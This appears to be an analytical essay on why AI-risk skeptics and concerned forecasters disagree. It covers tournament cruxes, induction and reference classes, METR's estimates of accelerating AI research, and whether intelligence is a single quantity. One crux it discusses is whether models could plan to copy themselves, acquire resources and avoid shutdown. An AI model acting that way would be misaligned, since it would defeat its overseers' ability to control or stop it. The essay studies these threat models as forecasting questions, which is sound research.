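The median person in each group expected to learn nothing about the risk from the answers to several popular questions. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. Another was whether AI would solve any of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026, but the median skeptic had expected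 to learn nothing about the risk from such a result.

Skeptics named findings that would worry them. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion in damage, and the second killing at least 100,000 or doing $10 billion. After both, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise to 1.3 percent, more than ten times what it was before. Their estimate is therefore an ordinary belief by the first of the five tests for a hinge. But it would still be far below the concerned group's, so the disasters would not have removed whatever keeps it low.

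### The best shared crux

The organization METR tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median skeptic 1 percent. One of two versions of this question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

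Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for Blake and a concerned participant, Yael.

| | Chance of a "yes" | Catastrophe: estimate now | Estimate after a "yes" | Estimate after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. The organizers combined the two forecasts into a probability of about 22 percent for a "yes", which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the organizers' logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35 percent.

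This is the source of the study's best-known result, that the best shared crux would close about 5 percent of the gap. In the most likely case, METR finds nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried. The result doesn't mean that either side expects to persuade the other or that they would meet in the middle. Measured in percentage points, the 5 percent also depends on combining the two sides' forecasts of a "yes". If we use Yael's own forecast of 31.5 percent, the possible rise and fall cancel out and Yael's average stays at 22.9 percent. The gap narrows on average only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does.

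We also can't conclude that 20 such cruxes would close the whole gap. If METR did find these abilities, other alarming events would probably happen too, and nobody asked for forecasts about combinations of events. Some skeptics would change their forecasts more than Blake would. After a "yes", one would go from 0.5 to 5 percent and another from 0.02 to 5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues add that if a single question could remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

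### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5 percent or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. Learning the researchers' answer was worth 2.4 percent as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen to the median concerned participant, and nothing to the median skeptic. On the same scale, learning the superforecasters' views was worth 1.15 percent to the median skeptic and 0.43 percent to the median concerned participant.

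Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating a change of mind as a sign that something important had happened than deferring to friends and coworkers. If careful forecasters who now dismiss the risk come to fear it, they have probably seen something alarming. One skeptic said that the alignment researchers think very differently and hadn't been convincing so far, so a change in their views wouldn't necessarily be a reason to follow them.

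The two groups therefore disagree about whose judgment counts as evidence. That comes close to a dispute over basic rules of evidence, but each group could give ordinary reasons for its choice. Superforecasters have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and alignment researchers know more about the technology. If one group's forecasts about AI kept coming true, the other might trust it more.

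### How wording and time horizon change the gap

The two groups agreed about more of the long-term future than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. The skeptics' median probability was 90 percent and the concerned group's was 88 percent. They differed over when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics said never. Some skeptics thought that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, or that societies would choose not to use powerful AI widely.

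At one participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and typical well-being falling below 4 on a 0-to-10 scale. The table shows how much the gap depends on the question.

| What AI might cause | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
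| Death of over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set of harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set of harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Some of this agreement is real. One skeptic said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, so the 2100 cutoff was much of the reason their estimate was low. The concerned group expected nearly all the danger to come before 2100, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over the whole millennium.

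But the two sides also disagree about which harms are likely, which the broad question doesn't show. The concerned group's median probability of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12 percent, and the skeptics' was about 0.02 percent. The skeptics were more worried about people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state (4 percent, against the concerned group's 2 percent). Nobody has a track record of forecasting the next thousand years, so agreement over that period may reflect how little anyone knows.

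Details of the definition also affected estimates. One skeptic raised an estimate to 0.3 percent, partly because they noticed that a disaster before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. They later cut it to 0.2 percent, partly because they worked out that a world economy below $1 trillion would mean at least 85 percent of the population had died.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown's CSET, uses a die to explain why wording matters so much when people know very little. Suppose you know that one face has a star and that three others might. Asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably say 1/6, counting only the face you know about. Asked whether a star could come up, you could say 4/6. Skeptics may be answering something closer to the first question about AI, and concerned people something closer to the second. If so, some of the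 gap between their estimates comes from how they turn ignorance into a number.

The groups also agreed more about what to do than about how likely the catastrophe is. Several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one called a 1 percent risk a high risk. Blake thought that policies should be the same for a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as for a 25 percent chance.

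### Other reasons why so few people moved

The institute recruited people because they disagreed strongly. The skeptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament and kept their estimates below 1 percent, so they had probably rejected at least some of the arguments before the project began. People with less settled views might have moved more. Many of the concerned participants also came through one foundation's network and may have shared more than a view about AI.

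Group loyalty may also have played a part. The organizers divided people into two camps, and some participants wrote about the other "team". Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics, and one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. But loyalty doesn't explain the spread within each camp. At the end, the skeptics' estimates still ranged from one in a million to 2 percent, and the concerned participants' from 2.4 to 55 percent. Loyalty also doesn't explain why all the movement in the concerned group was toward the other side.

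Nearly all the cruxes had to resolve by 2030, which left 70 years in which the catastrophe could still happen. One question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a year, ran until 2070. The concerned group's median was 43 percent and the skeptics' was 2 percent, with no overlap between the two groups. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, yet knowing the answer would probably move a typical pair further apart. A later deadline doesn't help when people disagree about what the answer would mean. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no connection. Within the concerned group, Vincent took it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, while Stella took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

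Vague questions made this harder, because two people could answer the same question while imagining different events. A concerned participant called Ume would have lowered a forecast of 60 percent to 3 percent if METR had found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Ume doubted that anyone would risk such a test on a dangerous system, and so pictured a well-aligned one demonstrating the ability harmlessly. Gus, a skeptic, pictured systems that were becoming hard to control, and would have gone from 0.5 to 5 percent. If METR published an actual result, both would read the same report, and some of their disagreement about it might disappear.

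People can also be wrong about what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. When participants spent ten minutes on the question about two growing AI disasters, a "yes" raised the concerned group's median to 37 percent. When they spent an hour on it, the median after a "yes" was 17 percent. This weakens the first test for a hinge, which relies on people knowing what would change their minds, because someone who can't name such a finding may still respond to one.

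### The case for a difference in worldview

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups also differ in worldview on matters beyond AI. They argue that if people disagreed only about facts about AI, learning a new fact would change their minds. But they concede that participants learned few new facts from reading each other's comments. When events did supply new facts, several concerned participants responded to them. The lack of movement in participants' views is weak evidence of a clash of worldviews, because two groups with very different priors and little new evidence would also have moved little.

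The reasons people gave are better evidence. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many steps, while concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed to species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but skeptics applied this to the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and concerned participants applied it to the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter.

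## Whether the future will resemble the past

Both groups in the forecasting project used the past as a guide, citing either slow change or extinct species. It would therefore be odd if they disagreed about the first candidate hinge, that the future resembles the past, although skeptics often accuse the other side of ignoring history.

### Hume's argument

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about things we haven't observed from things we have. In his later example, we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because bread has nourished us so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. The step from past loaves to the next one needs a further premise, called the Uniformity Principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. We could try to support this premise by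 pure reasoning or from experience.

Hume argued that no chain of reasoning supports the principle that the future will resemble the past. Pure reasoning, as he understood it, proves only claims whose denial is a contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that bread will start to poison us tomorrow. Someone who argues from experience that nature will stay uniform because it always has been is already assuming the principle. Hume thought people relied on it out of habit, as a kind of natural instinct, and he didn't advise them to give it up. Some philosophers reply that pure reasoning can at least show that the next loaf will *probably* nourish us, and others that the expectation can be justified without the kind of argument Hume wanted. None of these replies has won general agreement.

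The principle that nature is uniform looks like a hinge, because everybody relies on it and nobody can support it. Some remarks in *On Certainty* suggest that Wittgenstein saw it that way. In section 287 he observes that a squirrel doesn't infer by induction that it will need stores next winter, and that we don't need a law of induction to justify our predictions either. But philosophers dispute this reading. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Wittgentein y el principio de uniformidad de la naturaleza*, discusses section 513, where Wittgenstein imagines houses slowly turning to vapor and cattle that stand on their heads and laugh. Some interpreters think that Wittgenstein used hinges to solve Hume's problem here, by making uniformity part of what it is to reason from experience. Gómez Alonso thinks he was questioning whether the problem makes sense. On this view, the principle guides how people investigate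 nature, and their trust in it is practical, so it is neither knowledge nor a foundation for knowledge.

The principle that the future will resemble the past can't divide the two sides over AI, because someone who gave it up would have no reason either to fear AI or to feel safe from it. Even a concerned person who expects AI to speed up AI research assumes that computer chips will work next year as they do now, and that the methods that improved the last ten models will improve the next one.

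Gómez Alonso separates the general principle that the future will resemble the past from the question of whether we may project a particular regularity into the future, and the AI dispute is about particular regularities. Hume made a similar point. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he thought a single careful experiment can establish a cause, because people already accept from millions of other cases that like objects in like circumstances have like effects. Concerned and skeptical people both accept that principle but disagree about what AI resembles.

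### Grue emeralds and consumptive Englishmen

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that people can accept that the future will resemble the past and still not know what to expect. He invented the word "grue". With 2035 as the cutoff date, an emerald is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before 2035, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the same evidence supports two predictions about the first new emerald that a miner digs up in 2035. It will be green if emeralds go on being green, and blue if they go on being grue.

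Goodman answered the objection that the definition of "grue" contains a date by arguing that this depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before 2035, otherwise green) would have to mention the date to define "green". His own solution was to project the words that people have often projected before, which favors "green".

The history of technology can be described in two ways that differ much as "green" and "grue" do. One description is that important technologies take decades to spread. The other is that they take decades to spread *when people have to do the work of adapting to them*. Electricity and the internet fit both descriptions, because people have always done that work. The two make different predictions only for a technology that can do much of that work itself. Unlike the date in Goodman's definition of "grue",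 the extra clause has a reason behind it, since people's slowness to learn and reorganize caused much of the delay. A skeptic can answer that courts, customers and safety trials caused the rest, and will cause delays again.

Statisticians call a related difficulty the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate, which is how often something has happened. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn discussed the chance that a consumptive Englishman of fifty will live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty die at one rate and consumptives at another, and he belongs to both groups. An insurer would like to use only consumptive Englishmen of fifty, but the more closely a class matches the man, the fewer cases it contains. For AI, the class that matches best is machines more capable than people, which contains no past cases.

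The choice of reference class can produce a gap as large as the one in the forecasting project. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose a skeptic lists 1,000 important inventions, none of which ended humanity. Laplace's rule gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1 percent. Suppose a concerned person lists 18 species that met a far more intelligent one, 3 of which died out. The rule gives 4/20, or 20 percent. We picked these counts to land near the two groups' medians, so they are not evidence about AI. But both people applied the same rule of induction correctly, and their answers differ by a factor of 200.

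The skeptic's list has a weakness that the other list lacks, because nobody would have survived to record an exception. LeCun's history of countermeasures has the same weakness. The skeptic can partly fix this by counting smaller disasters, which would have left survivors to record them. For example, no invention has killed half of the world's people.

The cases on the list of species also differ too much to support a simple lesson. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300, and within about two centuries the moa, a group of large flightless birds, were extinct. The rats that came in the settlers' canoes spread across the country. People were much more intelligent than either animal, so the difference in intelligence can't explain both outcomes. The moa bred slowly and were good to eat, while the rats bred fast and were hard to catch. A concerned person has to say why humanity would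 be in the position of the moa, and a skeptic can add that the moa didn't design the Polynesians. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison at the start, and complain that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI much like a separate species.

### Two trends from one past

Skeptics mostly extrapolate from how slowly societies change and technologies spread, and, like LeCun, they expect countermeasures to arrive in time. People worried about catastrophe extrapolate from how fast AI's abilities grow. These trends can all be real and still lead to very different futures, because a quantity that doubles every year can stay too small to notice for a long time.

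In a hypothetical economy, AI produces 1 of the 1,000 units of output in 2026. AI's output doubles every year, and the rest grows by 2 percent a year. One forecaster projects total output at its current growth rate of about 2 percent. Another projects AI's output and the rest separately, each at its own rate.

| Year | Total output at 2% a year | AI's part, doubling yearly | Total if the two parts keep their own rates |
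|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 906 | 0.03 | 905 |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2030 | 1,082 | 16 | 1,097 |
| 2035 | 1,195 | 512 | 1,706 |

For 2021 the two methods differ by about a tenth of a percent, far less than the error in any real economic statistics, so no one can tell from the record which forecaster is right. Even in 2030, total output would be growing at only 2.7 percent a year, which people could easily attribute to a good year. By 2035 it would be growing at almost 20 percent. The second forecaster might still be wrong, since nothing doubles forever, and a curve that doubles until 2029 and then levels off fits the past just as well.

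Something similar has happened with real data. METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human expert time, that the model can complete about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* draws several trends through the same results. In one, the time horizon doubles every 7 months, and in another, which fits more recent models, every 3.5 months. A third speeds up for a while and then returns to the slower pace by the end of 2026. Starting from about five hours at the end of 2025, the slow trend reaches about 16 hours a year later and the fast one about 54.

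In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, which fell between these trends. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this already looked much too conservative, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The model came out two and a half months after the previous leader, by which time the slow trend implied about 6 hours and the fast one about 8. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with both trends.

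People can also agree on a formula but disagree about its inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both used the same formula to forecast how much AI would raise productivity, but their different assumptions led to very different conclusions.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

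The best recent evidence for the trend the concerned side relies on comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that the company is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guess that AI's help with the research causes about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

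Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

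The trend a person sees depends on which cases they count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the models Anthropic uses internally rule out that interpretation.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of AI progress. Progress also comes from companies using more computing power every year, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and tests matter equally, labor must increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate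 to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve.

Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra's calculation also includes an opposing trend, because researchers face harder problems as they get more help from AI. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a forecast of superintelligence depends on which effect is stronger, and a year of data is not much to judge that by.

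### More code, but not much more software

Skeptics can point to what happens to AI's output after it leaves the user's computer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. This matters because a comparison group from the same year would include some of the many developers who now use AI privately.

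Developers who used all three kinds of tool in the study, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits, which are small bundles of code changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software. The number of lines of code rose 17-fold. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps did not.

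Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Take one stage of production where AI's output and human review count equally. If AI's output rises to *m* times its old level and the amount of review stays the same, the output of the stage rises to

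(½*m*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

times its old level. Twice as much code raises output by 21 percent, and ten times as much raises it by 26 percent. With unlimited code, the increase is still only 26 percent.

Other evidence supports the bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, also found that gains in coding productivity didn't fully translate into more software. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They said the most valuable uses often meant reorganizing roles and workplaces. Factories had to reorganize in much the same way to benefit from electric motors. These companies were already customers, so others may be adapting even more slowly.

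People have been quick to pay for AI, however. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in early 2026. Todd explains that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, without either company needing to grow faster. Someone who projects each company's growth rate forward will expect the acceleration to continue until Anthropic dominates the total, while someone who doubts that any company can keep growing tenfold a year will expect it to end.

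### Why both sides can claim the same findings

A skeptic can accept all of METR's findings and point out that they concern well-specified tasks inside one laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt the products, and they expect each to happen at its own speed. On their view, METR measured the invention of methods, while Demirer and colleagues measured something closer to product development and adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore expect METR to find fast progress and Demirer and colleagues to find modest results.

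Someone worried about AI catastrophe can accept everything Demirer and colleagues found and still ask how long people will keep doing the review. The 26 percent ceiling holds only while people do a fixed amount of it. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30 percent, so the effect has grown with each generation. The researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. An AI company can also use better AI in its own research without first selling an app to anyone.

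Work inside AI companies has bottlenecks as well. In July, METR (2026) estimated how much researchers' total output would have risen if coding agents had multiplied the amount of code at Anthropic by eight. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, one standard economic model implies that their output rose by √8, or about 2.8 times. This assumes that each line of code is as good as before, which Chen and Stratton's results give some reason to doubt. But METR's November estimate measures how fast the models improved, so it already reflects any bottlenecks at Anthropic. The software study is therefore better evidence that AI will change the economy slowly than that AI research will stall.

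If both people would have given the two findings about the same probability in advance, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neither should change their mind much. But METR's estimate counts against any skeptic who thought AI was too unreliable to speed up research, and the software study counts against anyone who expected the amount of finished software to grow as fast as the amount of code.

The next such study could separate the two views if people said in advance what they expected. If AI takes over reviewing, releases should start to catch up with commits. If releases catch up but people still don't use more software, the skeptic will have found a bottleneck that AI companies can't remove by improving their models.

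### Which part is a hinge

The principle that the future resembles the past easily passes most of the tests for a hinge. Nobody can name a finding that would count against it, because to learn anything from the finding they would have to assume that it will continue to hold. The principle settles what counts as evidence about the future, and Hume showed that nothing more certain supports it. Hardly anyone has stopped relying on it. But in the dispute over AI, the apparent disagreement over it disappears when each side names the regularity it expects to continue instead of talking about "the past". Both sides are using the same principle, so it can't explain why one puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent and the other at 0.12 percent.

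Beliefs about the pace of AI fail the tests for hinge-like commitments, because people can name findings that would change their minds, and they do revise these beliefs. *AI 2027* moved its dates later during 2025, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people reconsidered their own timelines after METR's November report. Evidence can settle how quickly capabilities grow, how much of the growth reaches the economy, and whether people remain the bottleneck, even if it takes until the 2030s.

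The choice of reference class is hinge-like in some ways but not others. It strongly influences what a person counts as evidence, since someone who classes AI with electricity will study adoption, while someone who classes it with a rival species will study what it can do and whether it resists control. Rewording the disagreement also doesn't resolve it. But people can give reasons for their choice that are more certain than the choice itself, such as why electricity spread slowly or why the moa died out. They can also name findings that should make them reconsider. A skeptic might agree, for example, that an AI system that spread across the internet for months despite everyone's efforts to remove it would look less like electricity and more like the rats.

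A person could use both classes, giving 90 percent of the weight to the invented list of inventions, which implied a risk of 0.1 percent, and 10 percent to the list of species, which implied 20 percent. The combined estimate would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 percent. They would have to give the species list a weight of about one in a thousand to stay at the skeptics' median of 0.12 percent, or ignore the inventions completely to reach the concerned group's 20 percent. The exact weights depend on our made-up counts, but with any similar counts, a person would have to dismiss the other side's comparison almost entirely to end up near either median.

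People may have good reasons to reject a historical comparison. A skeptic can argue that the fate of the moa is almost no evidence about the risk from AI, because people design, test and sell AI. The two sides would then be arguing about what design and testing can achieve, which they can investigate. But a skeptic who says only that AI is obviously a technology, or a concerned person who says only that it is obviously a new species, is treating the choice of comparison class as hinge-like. Historical evidence can't show either of them to be wrong about the most important question, whether countermeasures would arrive in time when a single failure would be final.

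Unlike the comparison with electricity, the species comparison also assumes that intelligence is something a bird, a person and a machine can have in different amounts. It needs this assumption because it treats a future AI as differing from people in the same way that people differed from moa, with humanity now on the losing side.

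## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

People who liken a future AI's relation to humans to humans' relation to the moa tend to treat three claims about intelligence as one. The *statistical* claim is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The *causal* claim is that a single underlying capacity explains this pattern. The *practical* claim is that having more of what the tests measure brings power over the world.

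The argument for catastrophe depends mostly on the practical claim. In *Why They Disagree*, the study of podcast guests, four guests argued that people could not control an AI much more intelligent than themselves, because it could predict and exploit them. This argument works equally well whether the AI has one great ability or two hundred separate ones, as long as it can predict and exploit people. Refuting the causal claim therefore does not refute the argument.

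### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. To explain this, he proposed a *general factor*, which psychologists call *g*. It is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across the tests.

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial puzzles, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.8. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the three scores that captures the most variation between people. The tests get equal weight because their correlations are equal. If each test has a variance of 1, the total variance is 3, and the first component has a variance of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, or 87 percent of the total. Even if the tests were unrelated, the first component would account for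 a third of the variance, so 87 percent should be compared with 33 percent, not zero.

With *k* tests and an average correlation of *r*, the share is roughly

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component of human test scores typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance. With ten tests, 50 percent corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 between tests. Researchers have found this pattern in many populations, and *g* predicts how well people do at school and at work. The statistical claim is therefore well supported for people, and a modest version of the practical claim is well supported within the normal human range.

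The causal claim is more doubtful. Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a general capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small abilities that vary independently. Each test draws on 80 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 80. Any two tests will share about 64 abilities, since each ability in one test has an 80 percent chance of being in the other. The correlation between two tests is the number of abilities they share divided by the number each uses, or about 64/80 = 0.8. The first component of three such tests again accounts for 87 percent of the variance, although the abilities have no common cause.

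Correlations alone can't show which account is right. If Thomson was right, *g* is like a stock market index, which usefully summarizes what hundreds of companies are doing but doesn't cause it. But a person who is strong in most of Thomson's 100 abilities will still do well at nearly everything, so his model is no reason to doubt the practical claim. Other psychologists think that separate abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook.

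A general factor, *g*, also describes only how test-takers differ. Nearly everyone can pick out a cup on a cluttered table, so this ability hardly affects the rankings, even though engineers found it very hard to reproduce in machines. Finding *g* in people therefore doesn't give us a scale for ranking a person above a moa, or a machine above a person.

### What AI benchmarks have in common

Developers test AI models on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and researchers can analyze the scores as if the models were people taking several tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) did this for 156 language models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in scores, more than *g* usually does in people, and all ten benchmarks were strongly related to it. The paper treats this partly as a flaw in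 the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer found an even stronger pattern in 19 models and five benchmarks, where the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Some of this is because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with arithmetic scores among pupils aged 6 to 16, because both increase with age. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77 percent, which is still high.

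Earlier studies disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models, which found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. A later study found a factor related to every benchmark, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. None of these results suggests that each benchmark measures its own unrelated ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the naive assumption behind many leaderboards.

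Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialize. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four. The best of the newer models also scored close to full marks on some of the tests, so the small differences that remained may have been mostly noise, which lowers correlations. When Krakauer analyzed the old and new models together, the first component still accounted for 93 percent of the variance.

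Krakauer then subtracted the general component from the scores. In what remained, hard mathematics and hard science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and coding, while school arithmetic and hard science were negatively correlated. The remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that the general factor hides specialization. However, the general component is nearly the average of the five tests, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and the correlations will average around −0.25 whatever the models are like. The grouping of subjects is better evidence of specialization, though it too is based on 19 models.

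The causal claim is no easier to settle for AI than for people. Language models share a basic design and learn from much of the same text, and a company with more computing power usually improves its model at everything. Any of these could produce the correlations. The samples also include only language models. Adding chess programs and self-driving software would weaken the pattern, because a chess program plays chess far better than any person but can't do anything else.

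### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR relies largely on a version of this index for its estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, so it matters what the index measures.

The index uses *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. As Epoch AI explains, a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. This sounds circular, but a computer can find the set of values that best fits all the scores at once. The expected score is

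1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, one at 160 should score 73 percent, and one at 170 should score 88 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and the same *a*, the model at 150 should score only 12 percent. Epoch can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, proposes using it to detect the sudden acceleration that might follow if AI automated AI research.

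The index can't show that intelligence is a single quantity, because it assumes a single scale. Two models could get the same middling rating even if each excelled on the half of the benchmarks that the other failed. The evidence for one dimension is that the formula predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, the same pattern the factor analyses found. The units are also conventional, like degrees Celsius, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

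Current models are uneven in ways that a single number doesn't show. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on the Gemini models, said in 2026 that they were strong at code and mathematics but still couldn't learn from experience. Both AI camps also thought in 2025 that AI might still fail to book flights reliably in 2029. An index based mostly on errands on ordinary websites would probably show slower progress than one based mostly on mathematics and code.

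In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to remain uneven. They call AI a "strange" intelligence because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They warn that a system can make a silly mistake and still have great ability elsewhere, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it can do much besides IQ tests. They also point out that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence needs a scale to measure it on.

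### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who told Fridman that people could manage the risks of AI, said on another podcast that the concept makes no sense. He thinks people are highly specialized and only seem general to themselves. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough positions in memory.

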